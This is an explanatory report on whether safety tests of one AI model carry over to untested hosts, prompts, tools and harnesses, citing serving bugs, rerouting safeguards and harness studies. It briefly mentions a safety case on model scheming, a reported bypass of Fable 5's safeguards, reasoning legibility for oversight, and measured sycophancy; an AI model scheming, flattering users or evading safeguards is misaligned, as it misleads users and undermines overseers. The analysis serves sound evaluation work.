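# Evaluating one AI model across thousands of untested integration configurations

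## One model, many integrations: the terms and the argument to be tested

One company trains an AI model such as GPT-5 or Claude, and many others build it into chatbots, coding assistants and office software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field for policymakers, distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. The developer tests a model in a few set-ups before release. Other firms then run it on other hardware, with other instructions, tools and permissions, in more combinations than anyone could test. The question is what, if anything, justifies claiming that the model is safe in the combinations nobody has tested.

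People who make such claims do not always say what the claims cover. Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) about whether its model could scheme, that is, covertly pursue its own goals. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers report that they could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also the software, memory, tools and guardrails around it. The difference matters to a customer because a claim about the language model alone would apply in any product that uses the model, whereas a claim about the model plus its guardrails holds only in products with the same guardrails.

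### The parts, and who controls them

The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer fixes in training. It takes in text and produces text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that the model on its own answers one prompt and stops, with no memory between calls and no way to act.

To get that answer, someone has to run the model's weights on hardware. The serving stack is everything used to do this: the chips, the numerical precision and the inference engine. Numerical precision is how many bits the computer uses for each number; fewer bits save money but round more coarsely. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, define an inference engine as standalone software that can load a model of the standard "transformer" type and generate text with it. The host is whoever runs the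 serving stack, which may be the developer, a cloud company or, if the developer has published the weights, anyone with enough hardware. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) describes the resulting market, in which many hosts sell access to nominally the same model through different infrastructure.

The integrator is the person or firm that builds the model into a product or workflow. Integrators write the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before any user input. An airline might use it to tell a customer service bot not to discuss the weather, so that customers don't mistake its remarks for a forecast of delays. Integrators also choose the tools, which are functions outside the model such as a web search, a database or a program that executes code. The model requests a tool by writing in an agreed format, and other software must run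 the tool and return the result.

That other software is the harness. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, gives four conditions for a system to count as one. It must run the model in a loop of reasoning, action and observation; offer tools that let the model perceive and change something outside itself; manage what enters and leaves the model's context, the text the model can take into account at one time; and have at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions, such as a spending limit or an automatic check that a task is actually finished. A model plus a harness makes an agent. Some writers say "scaffold" for all or part of the harness. Evaluators also use "harness" for the software that runs a benchmark, which scores an agent from outside and does not help run the finished product.

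Users control less, but they choose the language and the task, and in many products they decide how long the model should reason or whether an agent may edit their files. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, describes a layered arrangement in which integrators (it calls them operators) customise the model within bounds that Anthropic sets, and users adjust it within bounds that the integrator allows. Integrators also accept responsibility for appropriate use on their own platforms. One person can fill several of these roles, as when a programmer builds an app and is its only user. The European Union's AI Act uses different terms, which are listed on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A "downstream provider" integrates a model into an AI system, and a "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. An integrator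 can be either or both.

So no single party sets the whole arrangement, and often none can see all of it. A developer may not know which engine a host runs. An integrator that pays per request to use the model may not know its numerical precision, and the host may know nothing about the permissions the integrator has given the agent.

### Counting the configurations

A configuration is one combination of hardware, serving software, prompt, tools, permissions and environment. Each of these is a factor, and each option for a factor is a value. The configuration space is the set of all configurations that the available values allow.

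Some configuration spaces are small enough to test completely. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tested every combination of the information an agent receives (four values), its reasoning (three), how firmly the prompt asks it to check its work (four), its time limit (three) and the size of the model (three). That makes 432 configurations, or 144 for any one model. A commercial model is used in a wider variety of configurations than this. The invented example below has ten factors with only four values each.

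| Factor | Four values | Who usually sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 16-bit; 8-bit floating point; 8-bit integer; 4-bit | Host |
| Inference engine | vLLM; SGLang; llama.cpp; LMDeploy | Host |
| Context limit (in tokens, or word fragments) | 8,000; 32,000; 128,000; 1 million | Host or integrator |
| Reasoning setting | Off; low; medium; high | Integrator or user |
| Type of system prompt | None; short role; long rulebook; invented persona | Integrator |
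| Tool set | None; file search; code execution; web browser | Integrator |
| Permissions | Read only; write after approval; write freely; administrator | Integrator or user |
| Memory | None; one session; one user across sessions; shared by users | Integrator |
| Language | English; Spanish; Mandarin; Swahili | User |
| Network access | None; internal only; approved sites; open internet | Integrator |

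Ten factors with four values each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 configurations. A model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so a single run of each configuration would reveal little. Running each one 1,000 times would require about a billion runs. At ten minutes per run, the middle time limit in Wiedmann and colleagues' grid, that would take nearly 20,000 years of agent time. Ten thousand agents working in parallel would finish in about two years, but the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

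Four values per factor is also a deliberate understatement. Pape and colleagues counted 200 inference engines in January 2026: 121 that users run themselves, 51 managed platforms and 28 services that route requests to other hosts. Replacing the four engines with 200 raises the total to more than 52 million combinations. "Long rulebook" also covers an unlimited number of different texts, and for most values even a complete test of the grid would cover only a sample of what each value includes. A few combinations are impossible because a web browser is useless without a network, but removing them from the original grid still leaves 983,040.

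### Three kinds of safety claim

Let p(c) be the chance that a run in configuration c fails, and let w(c) be the share of real use that happens in c.

A claim about the average over use concerns the sum of w(c) × p(c) across the space, for example that at most 1 in 100 of all the runs customers make will fail. A claim about every configuration is stricter, because p(c) must be at most 1 in 100 for each c, however few people use it. As an example of what a safety case might show, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives a claim of this stricter kind, that a system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes "in any realistic setting".

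A claim about the worst configuration describes how bad things get there. If it only set an upper limit on the failure rate, it would be equivalent to the every-configuration claim, because all the rates are below 1 in 100 exactly when the highest one is. But people who ask about the worst case usually also want to know the size of the loss. An agent that can only read files may fail often and do little harm, while one with administrator rights may do serious harm in a single failure. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US standards institute NIST, makes the similar point that an accuracy score counts an answer in the wrong format and the deletion of a company's live database as one failure each. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from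 government evaluators in nine countries and the European Union, suggests using mean accuracy to measure typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk.

The same test results can support one of these claims and give no support to another. Suppose the model in the ten-factor example fails in 1 run in 10,000 in almost every configuration, but in 1 run in 5 when five settings are combined: 4-bit precision, a million-token context, code execution, free write permission and memory shared by users. There are 1,024 configurations with all five. The developer, unaware of this, picks 1,000 configurations at random and runs each 1,000 times. There is about a 38% chance that this sample includes none of the 1,024. If so, the developer sees only about 100 scattered failures in a million runs.

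If customers are spread evenly over the space, the true average is about 3 failures in 10,000. The claim of at most 1 in 100 is then correct, and the tests support it well. For the average to reach 1 in 100, bad configurations would have to fill at least 1% of the space, and a random draw of 1,000 would almost certainly have included some. The claim about every configuration is still false, because 1,024 configurations violate it. In the worst of these, an agent with free write permission fails one time in five, and the million test results contain no sign of this.

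But customers are not spread evenly across configurations. If one product accounts for 30% of all use and has a bad configuration, the average failure rate rises to about 6 in 100, and the claim about the average fails too, even though the test results are the same. A deliberate search has the opposite limitation. If testers look for bad configurations and find one that fails one time in five, they have disproved the claim about every configuration and shown that the worst case is at least that bad. They have learned very little about the average, because they chose that configuration for being bad.

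### The argument in seven premises

An argument that runs from tested configurations to untested ones can draw on seven premises.

1. The model that hosts serve is the model that the developer tested, or near enough that the results still describe it.
2. The model's behaviour is stable, or changes predictably, as its surroundings change.
3. Failures that depend on the surroundings need only a few settings to coincide.
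4. Tests resemble real use, both in the tasks and in the mix of configurations.
5. Integrators keep to the conditions of use, meaning whatever must hold in an integration for the developer's claim to apply to it.
6. Someone sees the remaining failures and corrects them in time.
7. Experience in some configurations counts as evidence about others.

Premise 1 is the closest to indispensable, because without it the developer would have tested something other than what customers use. Whether the other premises are needed depends on which claim the developer wants to make.

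The average claim depends mainly on premises 1 and 4. If the developer draws its tests at random from real use, ordinary sampling statistics let it generalise from the sample to the rest, however the settings interact. It need not assume that behaviour is stable (premise 2) or that failures are simple (premise 3). It also need not assume that integrators obey the conditions of use (premise 5), provided the sample includes those who don't. In practice, a developer testing before release has no real use to sample. It has to guess the mix of uses and rely on integrators to stay within it, so it then needs premise 5.

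Sampling of this kind cannot establish the every-configuration claim, because it can always miss a small bad region. To establish the claim, the developer needs either premise 2 or premise 3. If behaviour were much the same in all surroundings, a few tests would be informative about the whole space, but Hugging Face notes that the same model can behave very differently with different prompts, tools and harnesses. If behaviour does vary, the developer can rely on premise 3 instead. When a failure needs only two or three settings to coincide, a fairly short list of configurations, called a covering array, can include every such combination at least once. A list built for three settings might miss the five-setting failure in the example. Part of premise 4 is still needed, because the tasks must be ones that could provoke the failure. The tests must also be repeated, because a single run has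 an 80% chance of missing a fault that appears in one run in five.

Premise 5 makes this easier by reducing the number of configurations. If the conditions of use fix permissions at read-only and rule out memory and network access, seven factors remain free and the million configurations fall to 16,384. But the claim then depends on what integrators do. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) consider an imaginary robotics company that wants to use a Google coding agent. They observe that a customer acquires the AI without the oversight that made the developer's claim hold. A developer could do without premise 5 by showing that its model is safe in any deployment setting because its goals are sound, but Barrett and colleagues know of no safety case that does this.

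A developer testing the worst-configuration claim can seldom be confident that it has found the worst configuration. Limiting damage, through tight permissions (premise 5) or quick correction (premise 6), therefore matters more than further search. Quick correction can make up for limited testing when harm builds slowly and leaves traces, as when bad advice shows up in chat logs, but not when the first failure is disastrous. It also depends on premise 5, because the integrator often holds the records that would reveal a failure.

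Premise 7 matters once the model is in use. A record of real use can then replace tests that merely resemble it, so the argument relies less on premise 4, at least for the kinds of use in the record. But premise 7 depends on other premises, because pooling records from many integrators assumes that they ran the same model (premise 1) and that its behaviour carries over between settings in some regular way (premise 2). Without that regularity, a million hours without incident at one company are evidence about that company's configuration and hardly any other.

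## Whether the model being served is the model that was tested

A language model can answer the same question differently each time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, the serving software picks one, and this repeats until the answer is complete. A developer's tests therefore describe a probability distribution over answers. Premise 1, that the served model is the tested model or near enough, is strictly true only if a host's service draws from that same distribution for every input. Identical weights do not guarantee this, and one of the best-documented failures happened at a company serving its own models.

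### How identical weights give different answers

A request passes through several pieces of software before it reaches the weights, and the answer passes through more on its way back. First, a script called the chat template joins the system prompt, the user's messages and any tool results into one string, with markers showing where each turn begins. The model learned one exact format in training and can behave oddly if it receives another.

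vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* documents how badly this can go. An engineer took Kimi K2, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI has published, and ran it on the inference engine vLLM. Moonshot's test sends 4,000 requests and counts the valid tool calls. Moonshot's own service produced 1,286, and the vLLM copy produced 218. In most of the failed cases vLLM had left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. As a security measure, vLLM drops any template option that a model's files do not explicitly declare, and Kimi's files had not declared this one. A second fault turned empty messages into stray fragments of code inside the prompt. A third lay in the parser, which extracts tool calls from the model's output. It threw away usable calls because their identifiers did not follow the official format exactly.

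Repairs raised the count to about 1,000, but more than 300 calls were still invalid. The model sometimes called tools that the request had not offered, such as an image generator from earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model's output to the tools on offer. vLLM had no equivalent. This matters for safety because someone who tested Kimi K2 only through Moonshot's service would wrongly conclude that the model never attempts such calls.

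Hosts may also accept less context than the model can handle. Depending on the software, an over-long request fails or loses part of its text. If the lost part is the system prompt, the model never receives the integrator's rules.

Rounding can also make the same model produce different outputs. Computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but they perform billions of additions per token and split each long sum into pieces. How they split it can depend on the batch, meaning the other customers' requests that the server is processing at the same time. The same request can therefore produce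 slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet times. This usually doesn't visibly change the output, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can decide which one the model picks, and that choice affects everything it writes afterwards. Setting the temperature (which controls randomness) to zero makes the software always take the most probable token, but it doesn't remove this problem, because the probabilities themselves have changed.

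Quantization, or storing the weights in fewer bits, causes larger errors. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so each weight is rounded to the nearest one. But the developer may have tested the model at low precision. The *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* from Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, lists the firm's reference set-ups. For DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the native format already stores much of the model in 4 bits. The served model differs from the tested one when a host quantizes it further than the developer did.

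A host's software can also ignore a setting. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, and within about a week Artificial Analysis had compared 11 hosts on problems from a mathematics competition, with reasoning effort set to high. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) lists six hosts with a median of 93.3% over 32 runs, while Microsoft's Azure scored 80% and CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed models, scored 36.7%. A Microsoft employee explained that Azure was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the effort setting and treated every request as medium. After a fix, Azure also scored 93.3%. Amazon's score fell from 83.3% to 80% in the updated results.

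Such faults can interact. Red Hat sells a package that combines vLLM with OGX, a layer that passes requests between applications and inference engines. In 2026, Red Hat tested all four combinations of old and new versions of the two. On multi-step tool use, gpt-oss-120b scored 44.8% with both old, 46.0% with only vLLM new, 43.6% with only OGX new and 51.4% with both new. Upgrading both raised the score by 6.6 points, although the separate effects, +1.2 and −1.2 points, add up to zero.

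### How much hosts differ

Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, tested how consistently hosted models label the same text. They used OpenRouter, a service that forwards each request to one of many hosts, to label sentences from British party manifestos by ideology. Eight models at 33 hosts labelled each sentence 100 times. Five model configurations on the researchers' own hardware brought the total to about a million classifications. Through OpenRouter, the share of sentences labelled the same way all 100 times ranged from 26% to 92%, depending on the model. On the researchers' own hardware at temperature zero, every repetition gave the same label.

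The 26% figure is less alarming than it looks, because one stray label in 100 disqualifies a sentence. If a model departed from its usual label in 1% of draws, about 37% of sentences would be unanimous (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A bigger problem for premise 1 is that, for five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within hosts. Sending every request to one fixed host, a common precaution, would therefore remove less than half of the variation for those models.

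Standard benchmarks may make hosts look more alike than they are. OpenRouter's *Provider Variance* (Clark, 2025) reports that the gap between hosts on gpt-oss-120b had narrowed considerably by September 2025, as hosts refined their software. On DeepSeek 3.1 the hosts' scores were close together, and even the only host running it in 4 bits was competitive. But OpenRouter also checked whether billions of real tool calls were in a valid format, named an available tool and supplied the right kind of arguments. Hosts differed significantly more on these checks, and in how often the model called a tool at all, than the benchmarks suggested. Clark published only samples of the data, in a post launching a service built on them, so the size of the gap is hard to judge.

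In November 2025, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* recorded 1,958 tool calls from Kimi K2 Thinking on the company's standard service and 1,984 on its Turbo version. On the host Fireworks, the model made 1,703 calls, 13% fewer than on the standard service. All 1,703 were valid, so a check for malformed calls alone would have found no problem.

Moonshot AI later widened the test. The company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many of the poor scores users reported came from wrong sampling settings, so Moonshot's own service now enforces the right ones. The new verifier first checks that a host also enforces them, then runs five benchmarks chosen to expose particular faults: a quick test of reading text in images, a harder test of image processing, mathematics problems with long answers that reveal quantization and memory errors, a test of tool calls, and a full coding task.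 A complete run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. That is practical for a host checking its work, but few integrators would do it before each release of their own product.

### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic serves its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs. Each needs its own optimised code, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes Anthropic as saying it has "strict equivalence standards" between them. Despite these standards, three bugs degraded the models' answers in August and early September 2025.

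The first was a routing error that began on 5 August, according to Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). Some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for contexts of a million tokens. The company's engineering account, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, puts the initial share at 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

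The second bug came from a wrong setting on TPU servers, which corrupted answers as the model generated them. According to InfoQ, it affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The third was a hidden fault in the compiler that translates code for TPUs. It broke a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens and affected requests to Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

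Overall percentages understate what some people experienced. Routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server would probably be sent there again for the next message. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Two integrators using Sonnet 4 in the same week could therefore have had quite different service depending on where they bought it.

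Anthropic opened a public incident only in early September, about four weeks after the first requests were misrouted. Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause, and at first they looked like normal variation. Willison quotes Anthropic as saying that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations where the faults appeared. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, run in more places, and better tools for following up complaints.

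Claude Code users reported poor quality for six weeks in 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes this to three changes to the product around the model and reports that the weights and API were unaffected. The complaints alone would not have shown which of these layers was at fault.

A safety claim about the average failure rate can still hold when some requests are misrouted. If a share s of requests reaches something the developer never tested, the average failure rate is at most (1 − s) × p + s, where p is the tested model's rate, even if all of those requests fail. The model in the earlier example had about 3 failures in 10,000 and a claimed ceiling of 1 in 100. At s = 0.8% its average cannot exceed 0.83%, so the claim holds even in the worst case. At s = 16% the bound is above the ceiling, so the calculation no longer supports the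 claim. The claim about every configuration has no such margin, because a misconfigured server is itself an untested configuration.

### Claude Fable 5: sending requests to another model on purpose

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Its launch announcement describes them as the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and went to a small group of organisations. Fable 5 was for general use, and classifiers (smaller AI systems) screened its requests. If a request concerned hacking, biology or chemistry, or looked like an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

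The system card, a technical report that Anthropic published on the two models, gives scores for Fable 5 with this rerouting switched on. The scores show how much the rerouting lowers performance on different tasks.

| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software repairs) | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
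| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |

On Terminal-Bench, 20.9% of Fable's trials triggered a safeguard, and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task. So a company building command-line tools might see several times the average rate of rerouting. The integrator's settings also affect what happens to a flagged request. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, Anthropic's own apps rerouted flagged requests automatically, but its API refused them unless the customer had enabled the fallback. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when each block counted as a failure.

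The rerouting then changed. Anthropic suspended both models on 12 June, after the US government imposed export controls in response to a reported way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced their return on 1 July with a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares scores from before the suspension and after the relaunch on Mercor's own benchmarks. Fable 5's software engineering score fell by about 10 points to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss was in diagnosing faults from production data, where the score dropped from 69.67% to 50.33%. Its score on professional-services tasks hardly moved, from 43.6% to 43.3%. Mercor attributes the drop to the classifier. The pattern fits that explanation, but the comparison can't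 separate the classifier's effect from that of anything else that changed in the relaunch.

In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a further update had cut biology-related rerouting by about 85%. Requests that were still rerouted went to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. An integrator that had tested "Claude Fable 5" in June was therefore using a noticeably different service under the same name two months later.

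Anthropic relied on premise 1 at launch. Its assessment found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, similar to that of Opus 4.8, and it inferred that Fable 5 would be similar because the underlying model was the same. That inference is reasonable for sessions that Fable handles alone. Anthropic also has results for Opus 4.8, so deliberately rerouting a request to that model from the start weakens a safety argument less than an accidental fault does. Handovers in the middle of a task are harder to cover, because Opus 4.8 then continues from plans and half-finished work that another model produced, and separate tests of the two models don't include that situation.

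The system card also describes a safeguard, which Anthropic has since replaced, against certain uses of Claude in developing language models. The safeguard altered the model's capabilities at runtime, and early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures. A customer who had verified the weights could still have been using a model that behaved differently from the one that was tested.

### Testing whether two services are the same

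Testers can check some layers of the serving stack exactly, because those layers should behave the same way every time. The same messages should always produce the same sequence of tokens, and comparing those sequences would have immediately exposed the missing marker in Kimi's prompts. Individual routines can have such checks too. InfoQ quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who found the apparent lack of such checks the most interesting thing about Anthropic's postmortem and noted that the company's remedies relied on more evaluations instead.

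The model's answers vary, so comparing them requires statistics and a reference. Moonshot uses its own service as the reference. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, an adaptation of Moonshot's test, sends the official prompts to a host and compares the host's tool calls with stored results from Moonshot's service. Artificial Analysis instead runs its own copy of the model as the reference, with the settings that the developer and the makers of the inference engine recommend. It gives the reference and each host the same three tests: 500 tool-use tasks three times, 250 hard academic questions ten times, and 25 questions about long documents ten times. It weights the tests equally and reports each host's score as a percentage of the reference's score, with a 95% confidence interval. It dates each result because hosts keep changing their software.

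Artificial Analysis calls a host "within range" if its interval includes 100%. This protects good hosts from being wrongly flagged, but it also lets worse hosts pass when the measurement is noisy. An interval from 85% to 103% would qualify. By the usual formula, a 95% interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean with three repeats, and about 0.7 with ten. The test with three repeats is tool use, where Clark found that benchmarks understated the differences.

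An equivalence test requires evidence that the host performs the same, rather than assuming it does until a difference is found. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, such as 2%. The host passes only if its whole interval lies between 98% and 102%. The interval from 85% to 103% now fails, and the tester must run more trials to narrow it. Artificial Analysis' rule would flag an interval from 98.5% to 99.5% as a significant difference, but the equivalence test accepts it because the difference is too small to matter.

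Both approaches compare scores, and two services can reach the same score with different answers. If each gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, they could still disagree on as many as 200. Another kind of test asks whether two services sample from the same distribution. The tester sends each prompt to both services many times and measures how alike the answers are, for instance by the share of positions at which they have the same token. Let A be the average similarity between two answers from the reference, B the average between two answers from the host, and C the average between one answer from each. Then calculate

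D = A + B − 2C

Statisticians call this the squared maximum mean discrepancy. If the distributions are the same, answers from different services are as alike as answers from one service, and D is zero apart from chance variation. Suppose the reference answers "yes" 90% of the time and the host 80%, both answer "no" otherwise, and similarity is 1 for matching answers and 0 for different ones. Then A is 0.82, B is 0.68, C is 0.74 and D is 0.02. To check whether chance could explain such a result, the tester pools the answers, reassigns them at random to the two services and recalculates D, perhaps a thousand times. If the original D is larger than 95% of the shuffled values, the services probably differ.

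This test needs no answer key, so it works for refusals or tone as well as for mathematics. With enough samples it will detect even harmless rounding differences, so the tester still needs a margin. It also covers only the prompts the tester tried and the servers that handled them. Anthropic's routing bug initially affected 0.8% of requests, so a batch of 100 independent requests would have had a 45% chance of missing it. With sticky routing, a tester whose session began on a good server would have been even less likely to see it.

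### Whether the serving stack changes safety behaviour

None of these comparisons between hosts measured whether a model refuses harmful requests. Moonshot and Artificial Analysis tested accuracy and tool use, and Higton and colleagues tested how consistently models label sentences. Equal accuracy is weak evidence of equal safety, because the two may depend on different things. For example, if a developer ran its safety tests with reasoning set to high, the results would not apply to the model Azure's customers were using in August 2025, regardless of how that model scored on mathematics.

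A comparison of DeepSeek's R1 model at two hosts suggests that a fault in the serving stack can look like a property of the model. An earlier paper, which used the host Targon, had found much of R1's reasoning hard to read. That finding matters for oversight because some safety methods depend on people or software reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* re-examined the finding using another host, Novita, which also appeared to run the model at 8-bit precision. Accuracy on science questions rose, particularly on those for which the original reasoning had been illegible. The new analysis concludes that if either deployment was defective, it was Targon's. This evidence covers only one model at two hosts.

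Repeating the safety tests at each host is feasible for common failures. Distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, takes about 2,300 requests to each service. Distinguishing 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000 takes about 235,000. Running that larger test on all 200 of Pape and colleagues' engines and hosting services would take 47 million requests, and someone would have to repeat them after every update. For rare failures, a developer will therefore have to rely mostly on exact checks of templates, parsers and settings, and on records of which software version and precision each host uses. Those checks can establish that a host has quantized the model, but not whether quantization has doubled a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

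## How behaviour changes with prompts, tools and agent software

Even if every host served exactly the tested model, integrators would still give it different prompts, tools and harnesses. Premise 2 is that the model's behaviour stays much the same across these differences, or at least changes in ways the developer can predict. In experiments that vary prompts, tools or harnesses, the average effect is often small, but in some individual cases the same change moves two models sharply in opposite directions.

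### Main effects, interactions and run-to-run variance

A main effect is the average change that a setting produces. In the simplest case, every model changes by the same amount. Suppose an integrator replaces a short system prompt with a long rulebook, and testers count failures per 1,000 runs:

| | Short prompt | Long rulebook | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| Model B | 90 | 110 | +20 |

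A developer that had tested model A with both prompts, but model B with only the short one, could add 20 to B's 90 and correctly predict 110 with the other prompt. Premise 2 depends on this sort of regularity.

An interaction exists when the effect of one setting depends on another setting or on the model:

| | Short prompt | Long rulebook | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| Model B | 90 | 70 | −20 |

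The developer would again predict 110 failures for model B, but the true figure is 70. The two models average 65 failures with either prompt, so the prompt's main effect is zero even though it changed both models' failure rates. The developer could discover this only by testing model B with the rulebook.

Run-to-run variance is the spread of results when nothing changes. Here an agent attempts the same task five times in each of two configurations and gets a score out of 100:

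| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration 1 | 62 | 81 | 70 | 45 | 77 | 67 |
| Configuration 2 | 74 | 58 | 83 | 69 | 66 | 70 |

Configuration 2 scores 3 points higher on average. But if a tester ran each configuration only once, configuration 1 would score higher in 12 of the 25 possible pairings. More runs would show which is better, but repeating the tested combinations would not show how an interaction affects an untested one.

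### Three harnesses and four safety benchmarks

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on the same safety questions, both directly and through three harnesses, and analysed 60,112 scored answers. The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A combination of XSTest and OR-Bench tests whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. The fourth tests sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. All except XSTest/OR-Bench are multiple choice.

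One harness, ReAct, lets the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools such as a calculator. Another adds a critic, a second copy of the model that reviews the draft answer for bias, falsehood and sycophancy. The first copy may then revise the answer. In the third, map-reduce, the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers each in a separate call and combines the results in a final call.

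The models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when asked directly. ReAct and the critic each lowered this rate by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point equivalence margin that Gringras set in advance. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

A 2-percentage-point margin is reasonable when a quarter of the answers are unsafe, but it is far too wide for rare failures. If a model fails 3 times in 10,000, an increase of 2 points would multiply its failure rate by nearly 70.

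Much of the map-reduce drop came from lost information. Gringras recorded what the harness passed along for 150 questions. The answer options were present in 75 of the 150 inputs to the splitting step, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to the calls that answered the sub-questions. Without the options, the model answered a multiple-choice question as an open one. The final call included the options again, and the model had to use the open answers to choose one.

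Gringras then restored the answer options to every sub-question for five of the models, using 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. Claude Opus 4.6 had given 189 safe answers when asked directly and 157 through map-reduce. With the options restored, it gave 186, recovering about 91% of the loss. The same change recovered 40% of the loss for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4.

The result therefore partly reflects how benchmarks measure safety. In a separate comparison on matched questions, models resisted sycophancy 33.7% of the time in multiple-choice form and 53.3% in open-ended form. Another model graded the open-ended answers, so some of the gap may come from the grading. Few customers ask multiple-choice questions, but a harness can also lose other parts of the input, such as the system prompt. In Gringras's map-reduce harness, the splitting call used its own system prompt instead of the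 benchmark's. If an integrator used the same design, its safety rules would not reach that call.

Harnesses with the same name can also have different effects. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek V3.2, Gringras's map-reduce lowered accuracy by 28 points, while a map-reduce chain built in LangChain, a popular agent framework, lowered it by 4 points. In the LangChain version, the calls that answered sub-questions also included the original question. Fifty questions is a small sample, but a developer that listed "map-reduce" as a single tested value would be grouping software with quite different effects.

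### Where the averages hide reversals

On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce appeared to do almost nothing overall. The table gives the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
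| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

Premise 1 failed during this test of premise 2, because Gemini 2.5 Pro served the requests meant for the sixth model, Gemini 3 Pro. Gringras had to discard 2,000 records, so Gemini 3 Pro is missing from the results.

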